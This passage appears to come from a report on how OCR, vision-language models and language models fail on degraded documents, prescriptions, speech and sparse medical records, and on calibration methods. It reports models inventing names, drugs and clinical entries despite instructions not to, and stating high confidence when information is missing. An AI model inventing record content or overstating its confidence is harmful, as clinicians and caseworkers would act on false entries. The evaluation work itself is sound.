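| Gemini 3 Flash | General vision-language model | 0.13 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | General vision-language model | 1.94 | 24% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General vision-language model | 2.29 | 27% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2 | Vision-language model for transcription | 3.42 | 59% | 3% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General vision-language model | 6.90 | 46% | 5% |

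The 59% figure for olmOCR-2 is the share of its errors on altered words in which it restored the original. The model transcribed about 95% of altered words exactly as printed, so silent correction was uncommon in running text. Gemini 3 Flash's results show that a general vision-language model can avoid it.

The alterations also led to more errors in the words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on the unaltered pages. On pages with shuffled words, it misread 2.93% of the words that had not been changed, about seven times the rate. For the two traditional systems, the error rate rose by a factor of at most 2.7.

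To find out when a model restores an altered word to its original form, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored 4.9% of the shuffled words and 6.0% of those with lookalike letters, but none of the random strings. It restored 8–10% of shuffled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. The model's attention to the highlighted word increased when the word was altered, so it had not just overlooked the change. Of the 20 shuffled words it restored, 19 were in the quarter whose internal representations stayed closest to those of the original words. The model seems to restore a word when the altered version is still close to one it knows.

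Correcting an obvious typing error in a letter usually does no harm, but changing text that only looks like an error can cause problems. If a claimant spells his name "Micheal" and the software writes "Michael", a search of the benefits database may not find him.

Claim and insurance numbers carry a related risk, because a system can't infer the next character from the surrounding text. Lee and colleagues tested this on 150 real business documents containing ten-character product codes. They scored each system by F1, which combines the share of codes it found with the share of its answers that were right. The median F1 was 69% when a vision-language model extracted the codes straight from the image, and 94% when one system transcribed the page and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then picked out the codes. Sonnet may account for part of this gap, since the models that worked directly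 from the image were all small.

Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a similar contrast in printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. When they altered the characters heavily, the median character error rate rose by 11 to 42 percentage points for five vision-language models and by 3 to 6 points for two traditional systems. The researchers note that some of the difference could come from difficulty with unfamiliar letter sequences rather than from repairs that look deliberate.

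On the real, unaltered scans, neither traditional recognisers nor vision-language models were consistently more accurate. Kraken, a traditional recogniser trained on similar books, had the lowest median character error rate in Arabic (3.1%) and tied for the lowest in Greek (4.1%). Tesseract, which was not trained on such books, did worse than most of the vision-language models. A benefits office that receives the same few forms every day might also do well with a recogniser trained on those forms.

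### Microfilm from a dictatorship

Adding artificial errors to clean print is a poor way to imitate a bad photocopy. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) uses 175 page images from the Berrutti Archive, a microfilm collection mainly of papers from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Most are typewritten reports, often with handwritten notes, and the scans are black and white with heavy noise. Researchers and human rights investigators use the archive to establish what the state did and to whom, so a wrong name can be a serious error.

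The team compared 17 open-source systems, which they could run without sending the images to an outside company. These are the character error rates for four of them:

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% |
| Surya | Vision-language model for transcription | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | Traditional OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
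| Tesseract | Traditional OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |

On the median page, Qwen 3.6 made the fewest errors of any system, and fewer than a third as many as DocTR, the best traditional system. But its mean error rate was slightly worse than DocTR's, because it failed almost completely on a small number of pages. An office that chose a system by its median alone would miss these failures.

Gardella and colleagues also examined the transcriptions by eye and found four recurring kinds of failure.

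Some transcriptions were incomplete because a model skipped the top, middle or bottom of a page, or got stuck repeating the same tokens. Long rows of dots often triggered the repetition, which is a concern for any office whose forms use dotted lines for answers. These failures raise the character error rate, and a simple check for very short or repetitive output would catch many of them.

Models also corrected spelling, and did so inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected one misspelled word and left another as it was.

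The more worrying failures were additions and substitutions. When a region was too damaged to read, most of the models the team compared wrote plausible words anyway, and different models wrote different words. In lists of names, some models added people who were not on the page, even where the print was clear. They also replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, usually where the original was perfectly legible. Such a substitution changes only a few characters, so it barely affects the character error rate (CER).

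The study gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them, so an office can't use it to estimate how often they will occur. It does show that they occur in systems with excellent median scores.

### Handwritten prescriptions

RxScribe Bench is closer to the work of a clinic. Somil and colleagues collected 200 handwritten prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India, with permission, and removed the patients' identities. Two people transcribed each prescription independently. They agreed exactly on 96% of the entries, and a reviewer settled the rest. The annotators also labelled each field as clear, partly legible, blurred or missing. Four leading models then transcribed each image three times, producing 2,400 transcriptions.

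The first two columns of figures below are F scores, which fall when a model misses, misreads or invents an entry. "Hard fields" are those the annotators found partly legible or blurred but could still read.

| Model | Score on medicine fields | Score on other fields | Hard fields attempted | Blank fields filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 58% | 78% | 78% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 79% | 81% | 17% |
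| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49% | 79% | 76% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47% | 76% | 80% | 21% |

Every model scored at least 20 points lower on medicines than on everything else. The comparison isn't quite fair, because near misses earned partial credit on fields such as diagnosis and address but none on medicines. The researchers attribute at least as much of the gap to this difference in marking as to any difference in reading. The medicine fields also include the active ingredient, which the models usually had to supply from their own knowledge because doctors tend to write a brand name instead. Wrong ingredients were more common than wholly invented drugs. Even so, a medicine score of 58% is far too low for a pharmacy to rely on without checking.

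The last column matters most for incomplete records. The prescriptions had about 19 blank fields per reading, and Claude Opus 5 filled in about four of them, while GPT-5.6 filled in one or two. The models invented clinical information as well as addresses and registration numbers. On average, they produced between 1.0 and 1.5 unsupported clinical entries per reading, which included symptoms, diagnoses, vital signs, allergies and recommended tests. For the woman with pneumonia, an invented "none" in the allergy box would be more dangerous than a blank, because a blank gives the doctor a reason to ask about allergies.

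An office that chooses the model that fills in the fewest blanks may get one that also attempts fewer hard fields. The two models that attempted the most hard fields, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, also filled in the most blanks. A model that tries to read faint handwriting may be just as likely to read a stray mark as text. With only four models, this pattern could be a coincidence, and the differences on hard fields are small, at most five points. There are also exceptions, since GPT-5.6 attempted nearly as many hard fields as Claude Opus 5 but filled in about a third as many blanks.

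On the hard fields they attempted, the models earned 58% to 63% of the available credit, compared with 73% to 79% on the clear fields they attempted. Somil and colleagues count a skipped hard field as a miss, since a person could read it, and give no credit for a note that the field contains something illegible. That is a reasonable way to score reading ability, but in a clinic such a note would be much more useful than a guess, because a pharmacist could look at the original or phone the doctor.

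### When the errors reach a search system

Many organisations now search their scanned files with a language model. Software splits the transcribed documents into passages, finds those that best match a question, and gives them to the model, which writes an answer. A transcription error may garble a key word and cause the search to miss the right passage, or the search may find the passage and pass the error on to the model.

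In an example from Gómez Rey and colleagues, OCR had read the name of the Visigothic king Liuva II as "Liuva 11". When someone asked which king Witérico had deposed, the system repeated the error and replied "Liuva 11". Software had also read the dagger symbol that marks a date of death as the letter t, so the text no longer showed that the person had died.

Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, measured how well transcription accuracy predicts the accuracy of answers. They collected 570 difficult documents from business use, with 3,402 pages in all, and transcribed them with ten systems. They then put every transcription through the same search and answering software, and used a language model to grade the answers. The relation between the two kinds of accuracy depended heavily on the type of document:

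| Type of document | Transcription accuracy | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked pages | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Tables that run across pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Very long pages, such as receipts | 23.6% | 42.6% |
| Pages where styling carries meaning | 82.9% | 52.8% |

A watermark spoils scattered characters, which the language model can often work around. It can't work around a transcription that loses information the rest of the text doesn't repeat. One contract in the study set a deadline of 60 days, with an earlier figure of 90 days struck through. The transcription kept every character but lost the strikethrough, so the clause read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model attributed the contradiction to bad drafting.

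People often cross things out on paper forms. Suppose a man claiming housing benefit writes that he earned £400 in a missing week, then strikes it out and writes £0. A transcription that includes both figures but not the strike-through has a character error rate close to zero, even though it doesn't show which figure he meant.

To find where the failure occurred, the team compared transcriptions from one of the best systems with perfect ones. On pages where styling carried meaning, using the system's transcriptions reduced the share of relevant evidence that the search found by 11 percentage points and the accuracy of the answers by 41 points. The search still found most of the right passages, but they had lost the styling that the answers depended on. On very long or very wide pages, both figures fell by 20 to 22 points, so the search itself was failing there.

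Page images preserve details such as a crossed-out figure, but GPT-5 answered less accurately from images than from transcribed text in a test by Sun and colleagues. They still used the transcribed text to find the pages. Average accuracy was 53% with images and 74% with text.

### Finding the doubtful readings

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to mark what it can't read. In the Uruguayan study, models were told not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for unreadable passages, but they still invented words where nothing was legible. Lee and colleagues had more success reducing unwanted corrections. When they told two models to copy typing errors exactly and correct nothing, the extra errors on altered pages fell by roughly 30–50%. However, the instruction also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's WER on unaltered pages from 0.29% to 0.66%.

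Another approach is to attach a confidence score to each field and have a person check the fields with low scores. Traditional OCR already produces scores for its matches. For a vision-language model, software can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer or prompt the model to rate its confidence.

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, compared several such methods on questions about text in images and videos. Their main measure was how often a method made the right decision, which means letting a correct answer through or withholding a wrong one. For the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, these were the averages over four sets of questions:

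| Source of the confidence score | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Average token probability | 67% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 65% |
| The model's own rating from 1 to 5 | 60% |

All three are too weak to protect a patient. Telling the model to answer "I don't know" when uncertain also worked badly. One set of questions gave one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for an abstention. This method averaged −0.16 points per question, while using a threshold on token probability averaged 0.11.

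Yao and colleagues then looked for signs of uncertainty inside the model. While a model produces an answer, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. The team trained a small classifier, called a probe, on these numbers for answers they knew to be right or wrong. Their best version trained one probe per layer and took a majority vote of the five that performed best. Across two models, this improved the share of right decisions by 7.6% over the best existing method. The strongest signals came from the middle layers rather than the last one, which suggests that a model can contain information about a doubtful reading that doesn't reach its output.

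This is an improvement, but a clinic could not easily use it yet. A probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies generally don't provide when they offer a model only through an online service. It also needs at least several hundred examples with known answers. The tests used charts, street scenes and general documents, so a clinic would have to check the probes again on its own prescriptions.

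A simpler test is to compare transcriptions from two different systems. In the Uruguayan study, different models invented different words for the same unreadable patch, so comparing them would have exposed the invention. Gardella and colleagues suggest that traditional OCR and vision-language models may fail in different places and that combining them could help, though they haven't yet confirmed this. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because two models with similar training may both change "Micheal" to "Michael".

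Offices can also catch errors by using what they know about the document. On a payslip, gross pay minus deductions should equal net pay. Offices can check a dose of 500 mg against the usual range for the drug, which would catch a misread 50 if 500 mg is implausibly high. These checks take almost no effort, and they work on the fields where the surrounding words don't help.

Fields that fail any of these tests can go to a person, who types them in from the image. For the most important fields, two people can type the value independently and a third can settle disagreements, as the RxScribe annotators did. Their 4% rate of disagreement shows that people also differ over bad handwriting. If nobody can read the entry, the office should mark it as illegible in the record. The standard codes for missing data have no specific entry for this, so the office would need a note or a code of its own.

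Automated checks and human correction reduce errors but don't remove them all. Suppose an office processes 1,000 forms with 30 fields each, and the software misreads 2% of the fields, or 600. If its checks catch two-thirds of the misreadings and people correct all of those, 200 wrong values still enter the database. The office won't know about them unless people also key a random sample of the fields that passed every check.

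An office that keeps only the text cannot tell a misreading from an error by the claimant, which is one reason to keep the page image. It is most useful to store every value with a link to the part of the page it came from, so that a caseworker who looks can compare them in a second or two. The office can also reread the page when better software appears, or when a claimant disputes what the record says he wrote.

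### Correction by a language model

A language model can also correct the text after OCR, without seeing the page. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether this helps.

Konstantinidis, Zahiragic and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, found large benefits from using language models to correct OCR text from Swiss newspapers published between 1762 and 2001. They transcribed 94 snippets by hand, read the same snippets with five OCR systems, and had ten language models correct the OCR output. Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the character error rate the most, by 44.5% on average. With EasyOCR, the weakest of the five systems, the rate fell from 10.9% to 3.4%.

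Gómez Rey and colleagues found that correcting OCR output with a language model made the results worse in all five of their pipelines. They used about 15 pages from each of 15 Spanish texts on the Visigoths. Marker, the best OCR system in the study, had a character error rate of 1.3% before correction and 17.2% after it. With Tesseract, the rate rose from 10.9% to 21.2%. The language model sometimes added explanations despite an instruction not to, and it changed text that was already right, such as replacing the Latin word "possessores" with the Spanish "poseedores".

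The studies most likely disagree because their models differed in size. The Spanish team used only Qwen3 8B, a small model that runs on ordinary hardware, while most of the models in the Swiss study were far larger. Konstantinidis and colleagues give the same explanation, and their results support it. Qwen3 32B, which is smaller than most of the other models they tested, raised the character error rate by 2.4% on average because it tended to add text. But it reduced the word error rate by 36%, so whether a model seems to help can depend on the measure.

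Size probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The Swiss prompts included worked examples and limits on length, while the Spanish prompt gave only a list of rules. The material matters too. Karamolegkou and colleagues applied the same correction procedure to Greek and Arabic, and it significantly improved four of seven systems in Greek but significantly worsened six of seven in Arabic. Nobody has run the Swiss team's models and prompts on the Spanish texts, which would show how much of the difference is due to each.

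Correcting the text also helped search less than one might expect. Konstantinidis and colleagues ran 384 questions against a collection of 500,000 newspaper segments, before and after correcting the text. When the search matched both words and meanings and used ten passages per question, correction raised the score for correct answers from 61.4% to 62.6% but lowered a measure of how well the search ranked the passages from 74.4% to 69.7%. When the team added a second model to reorder the results, correction improved both measures by about two points.

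A language model that corrects a patient's file without the page image has to guess at unclear words. Suppose OCR returns "hydr_zine". The page might show hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, or hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The model can choose the drug that better fits the rest of the letter, and it will often be right, but it also removes the garbled word that would have prompted a pharmacist to check. And if OCR has read 50 as 500, the text may not look wrong at all. A clinic that uses this method should keep the uncorrected text, exclude names, numbers and doses from correction, and show which words the model changed. The Swiss results justify using a large model to make old letters easier to read and search, but they don't show that its corrections are safe to prescribe from.

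### Speech

Clinics and benefit offices increasingly record conversations and have software write them up. Usually, speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, which a language model then condenses into a note. A fact can go missing at either step.

The WER has the same weakness for transcripts as it does for pages. If the woman with pneumonia says "I did not get a rash from the tablets, it was the injection", and the software drops the word "not", the transcript names the wrong drug. In a 1,500-word consultation, that omission alone gives a WER of just 0.07%. Software can easily miss short words such as "no" and "not" when someone speaks quickly or coughs. Recognisers that generate text token by token can also invent words, for the same reason that vision-language models do, particularly during pauses or background noise, when the sound provides little evidence.

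The summary raises a different problem because it is meant to leave things out. A twelve-minute conversation may become ten lines, and the model has to choose which details to keep. If the patient mentions the rash in passing while talking about her holiday, the note may omit it. A later reader can't tell from the note whether the doctor never asked about allergies, the patient said she had none, or the model left out her answer. The codes for missing data distinguish the first two, but only if the software that writes the note records which one applies.

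A note can also contain more than was said. If its template has a heading for allergies, a model may write "none known" because nobody mentioned any. Similarly, a note of a benefits interview can leave out the claimant's uncertainty. A claimant who says "I think I got nothing that week, but I'd have to check" has not declared an income of zero, but if the note records "£0", he may later appear to have made a false statement.

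Most of the remedies for paper have a counterpart for speech. Software can mark inaudible passages, link each line of the note to the moment in the recording that supports it, and leave a heading empty if nobody discussed it. It can also read back the most important facts, such as allergies, doses and earnings, while the person is still there to correct them. Keeping the recording serves the same purpose as keeping an image of the page, but it is more intrusive because the recording also contains everything the patient said that isn't in the note. An office that deletes the recording soon afterwards to protect privacy has to check the note against it first.

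## Can a system's confidence be trusted when there is little data?

Prediction models, document readers and language models can attach a probability or confidence score to their output. Staff could use this number to decide which cases to review, provided it falls when the system has too little data. Often it doesn't fall far enough, and the usual checks can miss this because they average over everyone.

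### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. Among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% should have the event. If $\hat p$ is the stated probability, and $Y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, this means

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

For a system that gives an answer and a confidence score, $Y = 1$ means that the answer is right.

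The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a model halved every risk it reported, its AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a 20% risk would appear to have 10%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does measure it. An analyst sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and finds the difference in each bin between the average stated probability $\bar p_m$ and the share of events $\bar y_m$. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions $n_m$ in each bin:

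$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\bar y_m - \bar p_m\right|$$

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each stated probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and one who always says 50% has a score of 0.25. Unlike the expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score also improves when a model separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A model that gives every patient the average risk has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is worse than that of a calibrated model that separates them.

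### Two meanings of "little data"

"Little data" can mean that the file has few facts about this person. If a model is given only that a woman is 58 and has pneumonia, it can at best report the average risk for such women. That figure can be perfectly calibrated and still be of little help to her doctor, who wants to know whether she is one of the sicker ones. Answering that requires more information about her.

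The second is that the training data contain few people like her. Suppose they include ten similar patients, one of whom died. The model may report a 10% risk, but a 95% confidence interval for the true risk runs from about 0.3% to 45%. If 100 of 1,000 similar patients had died, the model would still report 10%, but the interval would be 8% to 12%. Finding out more about the woman doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse, since each extra detail leaves fewer patients who match her. The developers need data from more patients, or a simpler model that groups patients more broadly.

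Missing entries can leave a model with few facts about a patient and few similar patients in its training data. A model with 20 inputs can encounter more than a million ($2^{20}$) patterns of missing entries, so a patient with an unusual pattern has few counterparts in that data.

### How an exact average hides an error

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk, and 100 of them have the event. The average is exactly right, and the ECE is zero. But the result looks different when an analyst separates the patients by how complete their records are:

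| Records | Patients | Predicted events | Actual events | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 900 | 90 | 80 | 8.9% |
| Sparse | 100 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

The risk for patients with sparse records is double the model's estimate. If the clinic gives extra care to anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%, none of these patients will get it.

The error barely affects the Brier score. This model scores 0.0900, and one that correctly assigned 8.9% to the first group and 20% to the second would score 0.0889. A hospital comparing the two might reasonably think the difference too small to matter.

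What the clinic needs is calibration within each pattern of missing entries. If $M$ is the pattern, the condition is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = p,\ M = m) = p$$

A system's confidence is harder to check when there is little data, because each pattern of missing data has fewer patients. Suppose the system predicts a 10% risk for 100 patients with sparse records, and 20 of them have the event. The hospital can be fairly sure that something is wrong, because 20 or more events would happen only about 0.2% of the time if the true risk were 10%. With ten such patients, two or more events would happen by chance 26% of the time.

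### Audits that look for local errors

A hospital may not know in advance which groups of patients to check separately. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that finds the groups automatically. Software trains a random forest on one set of patients to predict the outcome, and puts patients in the same "pocket" if the trees tend to sort them alike. It then uses a different set of patients to compare the audited model's predictions with outcomes in each pocket. The confidence intervals account for the higher chance of a false alarm when many pockets are tested.

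The researchers applied this to APACHE IVa, a score that intensive care units use to estimate the risk of death, with 20,923 stays at 40 US hospitals:

| Pocket | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All stays | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Mostly ventilated patients | 21.2% | 16.9% |
| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Low risk, mostly without a blood gas test | 5.4% | 2.4% |

The low-risk pocket held half of the stays, and the score put their risk at more than twice the actual level. This error is the opposite of the one in the invented example, where sparse records hid high risk. Doctors order a blood gas test when they are worried about a patient's breathing or circulation, so a missing test may be a good sign that the score doesn't fully use. The team added this analysis after seeing the audit data, so it is exploratory. The finding for the low-risk pocket also met a stricter threshold,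 but the one for ventilated patients didn't.

Another of their audits found errors that cancelled out almost exactly. It used synthetic records based on a commercial algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The team converted the algorithm's score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, though health systems did not use it that way. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, and the actual average was 1.36. But the score underpredicted by 0.78 conditions for the sickest third and overpredicted for every other group. The largest overprediction was for people with no routine laboratory tests but higher past costs, at 0.92 conditions predicted against 0.20 observed.

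The audit can also distinguish two reasons why a model does worse for one group. In the same records, 49% of Black patients were in the pocket with the large underprediction, compared with 33% of white patients. Within that pocket, the score also underpredicted Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. A clinic could concentrate on completing records if one group's are more often sparse, but that may not be enough if the model errs more for that group even when the records are alike.

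Rare patterns of missing data are still hard to audit. Modenesi and colleagues test a pocket of patients only if it has at least 100 patients and enough expected events, and they report the rest as untested. In the intensive care data, they couldn't compare Hispanic with white patients because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in too few hospitals. In simulations, the audit also tended to miss errors tied to a feature that doesn't predict the outcome. If a random software fault loses some of a clinic's test results, the affected patients might therefore be scattered across pockets, and averaging would hide the error. A separate check of patients grouped by missing field would be sensible.

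### Ranges with a guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of possible answers, and guarantees how often that range or set will contain the true one. Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. The hospital works out how far off the model was for each of 99 past patients who were not in the training data, and takes the 90th smallest error, which might be three days. If the model then predicts five days for a new patient, the hospital reports a range of two to eight days.

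The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, her error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the smallest 90 is therefore 90%. In general, if $C(X)$ is the range for a patient with data $X$ and $\alpha$ is the error rate the hospital accepts,

$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

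This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model will give wide ranges. Coverage is the share of patients whose range contains the true value.

*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023), by the statistician Margaux Zaffran and co-authors, proves that the coverage guarantee still holds if the hospital fills the gaps by almost any method of imputation, whatever the reason the entries are missing. But the guarantee is an average over all patients. Coverage might be 92% for 900 patients with full records and 72% for 100 with sparse ones, which averages 90%. This can happen because the model usually makes larger errors when it has less data, while the hospital adds the same three days either side of every prediction.

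A stronger aim is to guarantee the coverage for every pattern of missing entries:

$$P\big(Y \in C(X, M) \mid M = m\big) \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every pattern } m$$

The proposed correction measures the errors on records with the same gaps as the new patient's. If she has no blood gas result, the software hides that result in the past patients' records, repeats the predictions and uses the new errors to set the range. One version uses only past patients whose records contain every result hers does, which may leave too few. Another uses all past patients but has to hide some of the new patient's data to match theirs, so its ranges tend to be too wide.

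The proof assumes that entries are missing completely at random. The correction would go wrong at the invented hospital whose untested patients had a 2% risk of death. Hiding everyone's test results would produce a comparison group with a 5.6% risk, because the group would include patients who had worried their doctors enough to be tested.

### What no method can guarantee

Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* that any such correction has a limit. A method that guarantees coverage for every pattern of missing entries, without assumptions about the data, must usually return a range that includes every possible value when the pattern is rare. Useful ranges for rare patterns need assumptions both about how entries go missing and about how the gaps relate to the outcome. It isn't enough to assume only that entries are missing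 completely at random, or only that the gaps reveal nothing more about the outcome once all the values are known.

To guarantee 90% coverage using only patients with one particular pattern, a hospital needs at least nine of them. With eight, a new patient's error has a one in nine chance of exceeding the largest of theirs, so even a margin as wide as that largest error guarantees only about 89% coverage.

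In simulations, the correction worked in many settings that the proof doesn't cover, including ones where the chance of a gap depended on the missing value. It failed when the gaps themselves carried information about the outcome, as gaps in medical records often do, unless the missing values were imputed accurately.

Two later methods relax the assumptions. One, *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025), fills the gaps in past patients' records, then hides entries to match the new patient's gaps. It then gives more weight to the past patients who most resemble real patients with that pattern of gaps. The guarantee holds whatever the reason the data are missing, but only if the weights are right, and the hospital has to estimate them from the data.

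*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees that accept missing values instead of filling them in. Its method learns how large prediction errors tend to be from where the trees place a patient and which entries she lacks. It guarantees coverage among, for example, all patients without a blood gas result, whatever the reason it is missing. Among patients with exactly the same entries missing, the general version guarantees coverage only approximately.

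The researchers tested the new method by predicting how long intensive care patients would stay, using 300 inputs and 50 patterns of missing data among the test patients. The older correction that requires matching gaps gave extremely wide ranges, and the one that uses all past patients didn't finish in a reasonable time. With the new method, coverage fell short of 90% by an average of less than half a percentage point across the patterns. When the researchers replaced the trees with imputed values, the ranges were about as wide, but the average shortfall was 4.9 points and coverage was below 90% for 27 of the 50 patterns.

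Even with the new method, coverage was below 85% for a few patterns, which appeared fewer than two times on average among the 1,000 patients whose data were used to set the ranges. The stated range is still least reliable for patients with the rarest patterns. A hospital that needs the guarantee for these patients has to accept a very wide range, which at least makes it obvious to a doctor that the model can't help.

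### What language models say about their own confidence

A language model can give a confidence figure with its answer, but that figure is not guaranteed to match how often the model is right. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they replaced the right answer with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

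| Model | Right answers, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Stated confidence, right answer removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 81% | 69% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 91% | 86% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71% | 90% | 87% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 91% | 96–97% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | 99% | over 99% | 24% |

GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, and its confidence fell by 12 points when the right answer was removed. It still picked a wrong answer to four in five of the altered questions, but only 19% of its responses were both wrong and above 80% confidence. Withholding answers below 80% confidence would therefore have caught about three-quarters of these errors, but almost none of Mistral's. It would probably also have withheld many of GPT-5's good answers to the original questions, where its average confidence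 was only 81%.

For the two small open models, the probability of the answer token was a better warning than the confidence they stated. When the right answer was missing, Llama stated about 97% confidence on average, but the average probability of the option it chose was 28%, close to the 25% expected from a random choice among four. GPT-4o's token probabilities stayed high, at 88%, so this check would not have helped for GPT-4o.

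The experiment is an imperfect test of incomplete records because the questions kept all their facts. A model that can identify the right drug but can't find it in the list may be right not to answer that information is insufficient. The study also added warnings to the original questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete, and counted it as a failure if a model's confidence stayed the same. But nothing was missing and accuracy hardly changed, so a calibrated model's confidence should have stayed about the same.

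### A thousand headache consultations

Auger and Scott (2026) removed facts about patients in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*. They simulated 1,000 consultations about headache and facial pain, spread evenly over 33 diagnoses. A scripted doctor asked about 40 clinical features, or only 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini then read the transcripts, listed possible diagnoses and made decisions about tests, drugs and follow-up. For scans and lumbar punctures (which sample the fluid around the spinal cord), the models could reply that it was inappropriate to decide.

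| | GPT-5.2, all features | GPT-5.2, 20% of features | GPT-5-mini, all features | GPT-5-mini, 20% of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to decide on a test | 5.2% | 13.8% | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| Average number of diagnoses listed | 5.28 | 5.27 | 5.42 | 5.26 |
| Emergencies sent to routine care or self-care | 7.0% | 42.9% | 9.3% | 54.8% |

GPT-5.2 still made a firm decision about tests 86% of the time when four-fifths of the history was missing. Its list of diagnoses didn't get longer, although more conditions were possible. With a full history, the list included the true diagnosis in 97.5% of cases, so the trouble with only a fifth of the history was not a lack of medical knowledge.

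When a patient may have bleeding around the brain, the need for a lumbar puncture depends partly on whether 12 hours have passed since the headache began. Some transcripts omitted when it began. That gap alone could change the decision, but the models still gave firm answers for or against the procedure. Auger and Scott also report that when both models had 40% of the features or fewer, they rejected every lumbar puncture that was indicated for such bleeding. Judging by the percentages, there seem to have been only 16 relevant cases across all levels of completeness, so this result covers a handful of patients at most.

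The triage result is the most alarming, but it needs careful interpretation. The models had to choose one of four options, ranging from going to an emergency department at once to self-care, and could not answer "cannot tell". Emergencies were also far more common in the simulation than among ordinary patients with headaches, and the models weren't told this. If the missing 80% of a history includes every sign of danger, migraine may well be the more probable diagnosis on the remaining information. Even so, a doctor who knew that most of the questions had not been asked would have good reason to choose urgent review, because missing a brain haemorrhage is much worse than an unnecessary visit.

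GPT-5.2 also made this mistake more often for women, sending 23.5% of their emergencies to routine care or self-care compared with 7.3% of men's. The difference was largest for women aged 30 to 50 and for patients of unknown age.

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, cite these results as evidence that models stay confident as histories get sparser. But Auger and Scott measured how often the models declined to decide, and did not ask them for a confidence figure. GPT-5.2 might have reported lower confidence if asked, as GPT-5 did in the exam experiment. Even so, a clinic that relied on the model to decline without being prompted would have received firm advice in nearly every case. OpenAI has released newer models since both studies, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

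### Answering only when confident

If a system's confidence carries some information, an office can let the system answer only above a threshold and send the other cases to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. For a threshold $\tau$ and confidence $c$, the two quantities that matter are the share of cases the system answers and its error rate on those cases:

$$\text{share answered} = P(c \ge \tau), \qquad \text{error rate} = P(\text{wrong} \mid c \ge \tau)$$

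Raising the confidence threshold for answering means the system answers a smaller share of questions. It also reduces the error rate among those answers, as long as more confident answers are more often right. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of an autonomous primary care system that used a confidence threshold. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of consultations above the threshold and 87.0% of those below it, so the confidence score was informative. But the study included only consultations about a single problem with a fairly definite diagnosis, so it provides little evidence about patients whose histories leave the diagnosis open.

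A threshold can also make a model less fair while its average improves. Suppose a model is right for 90% of 900 patients with full records and for 70% of 100 with sparse ones. The clinic then introduces a threshold:

| | Full records | Sparse records | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right if the model answers everyone | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Patients above the threshold | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| Right among those patients | 98% | 50% | 95.7% |

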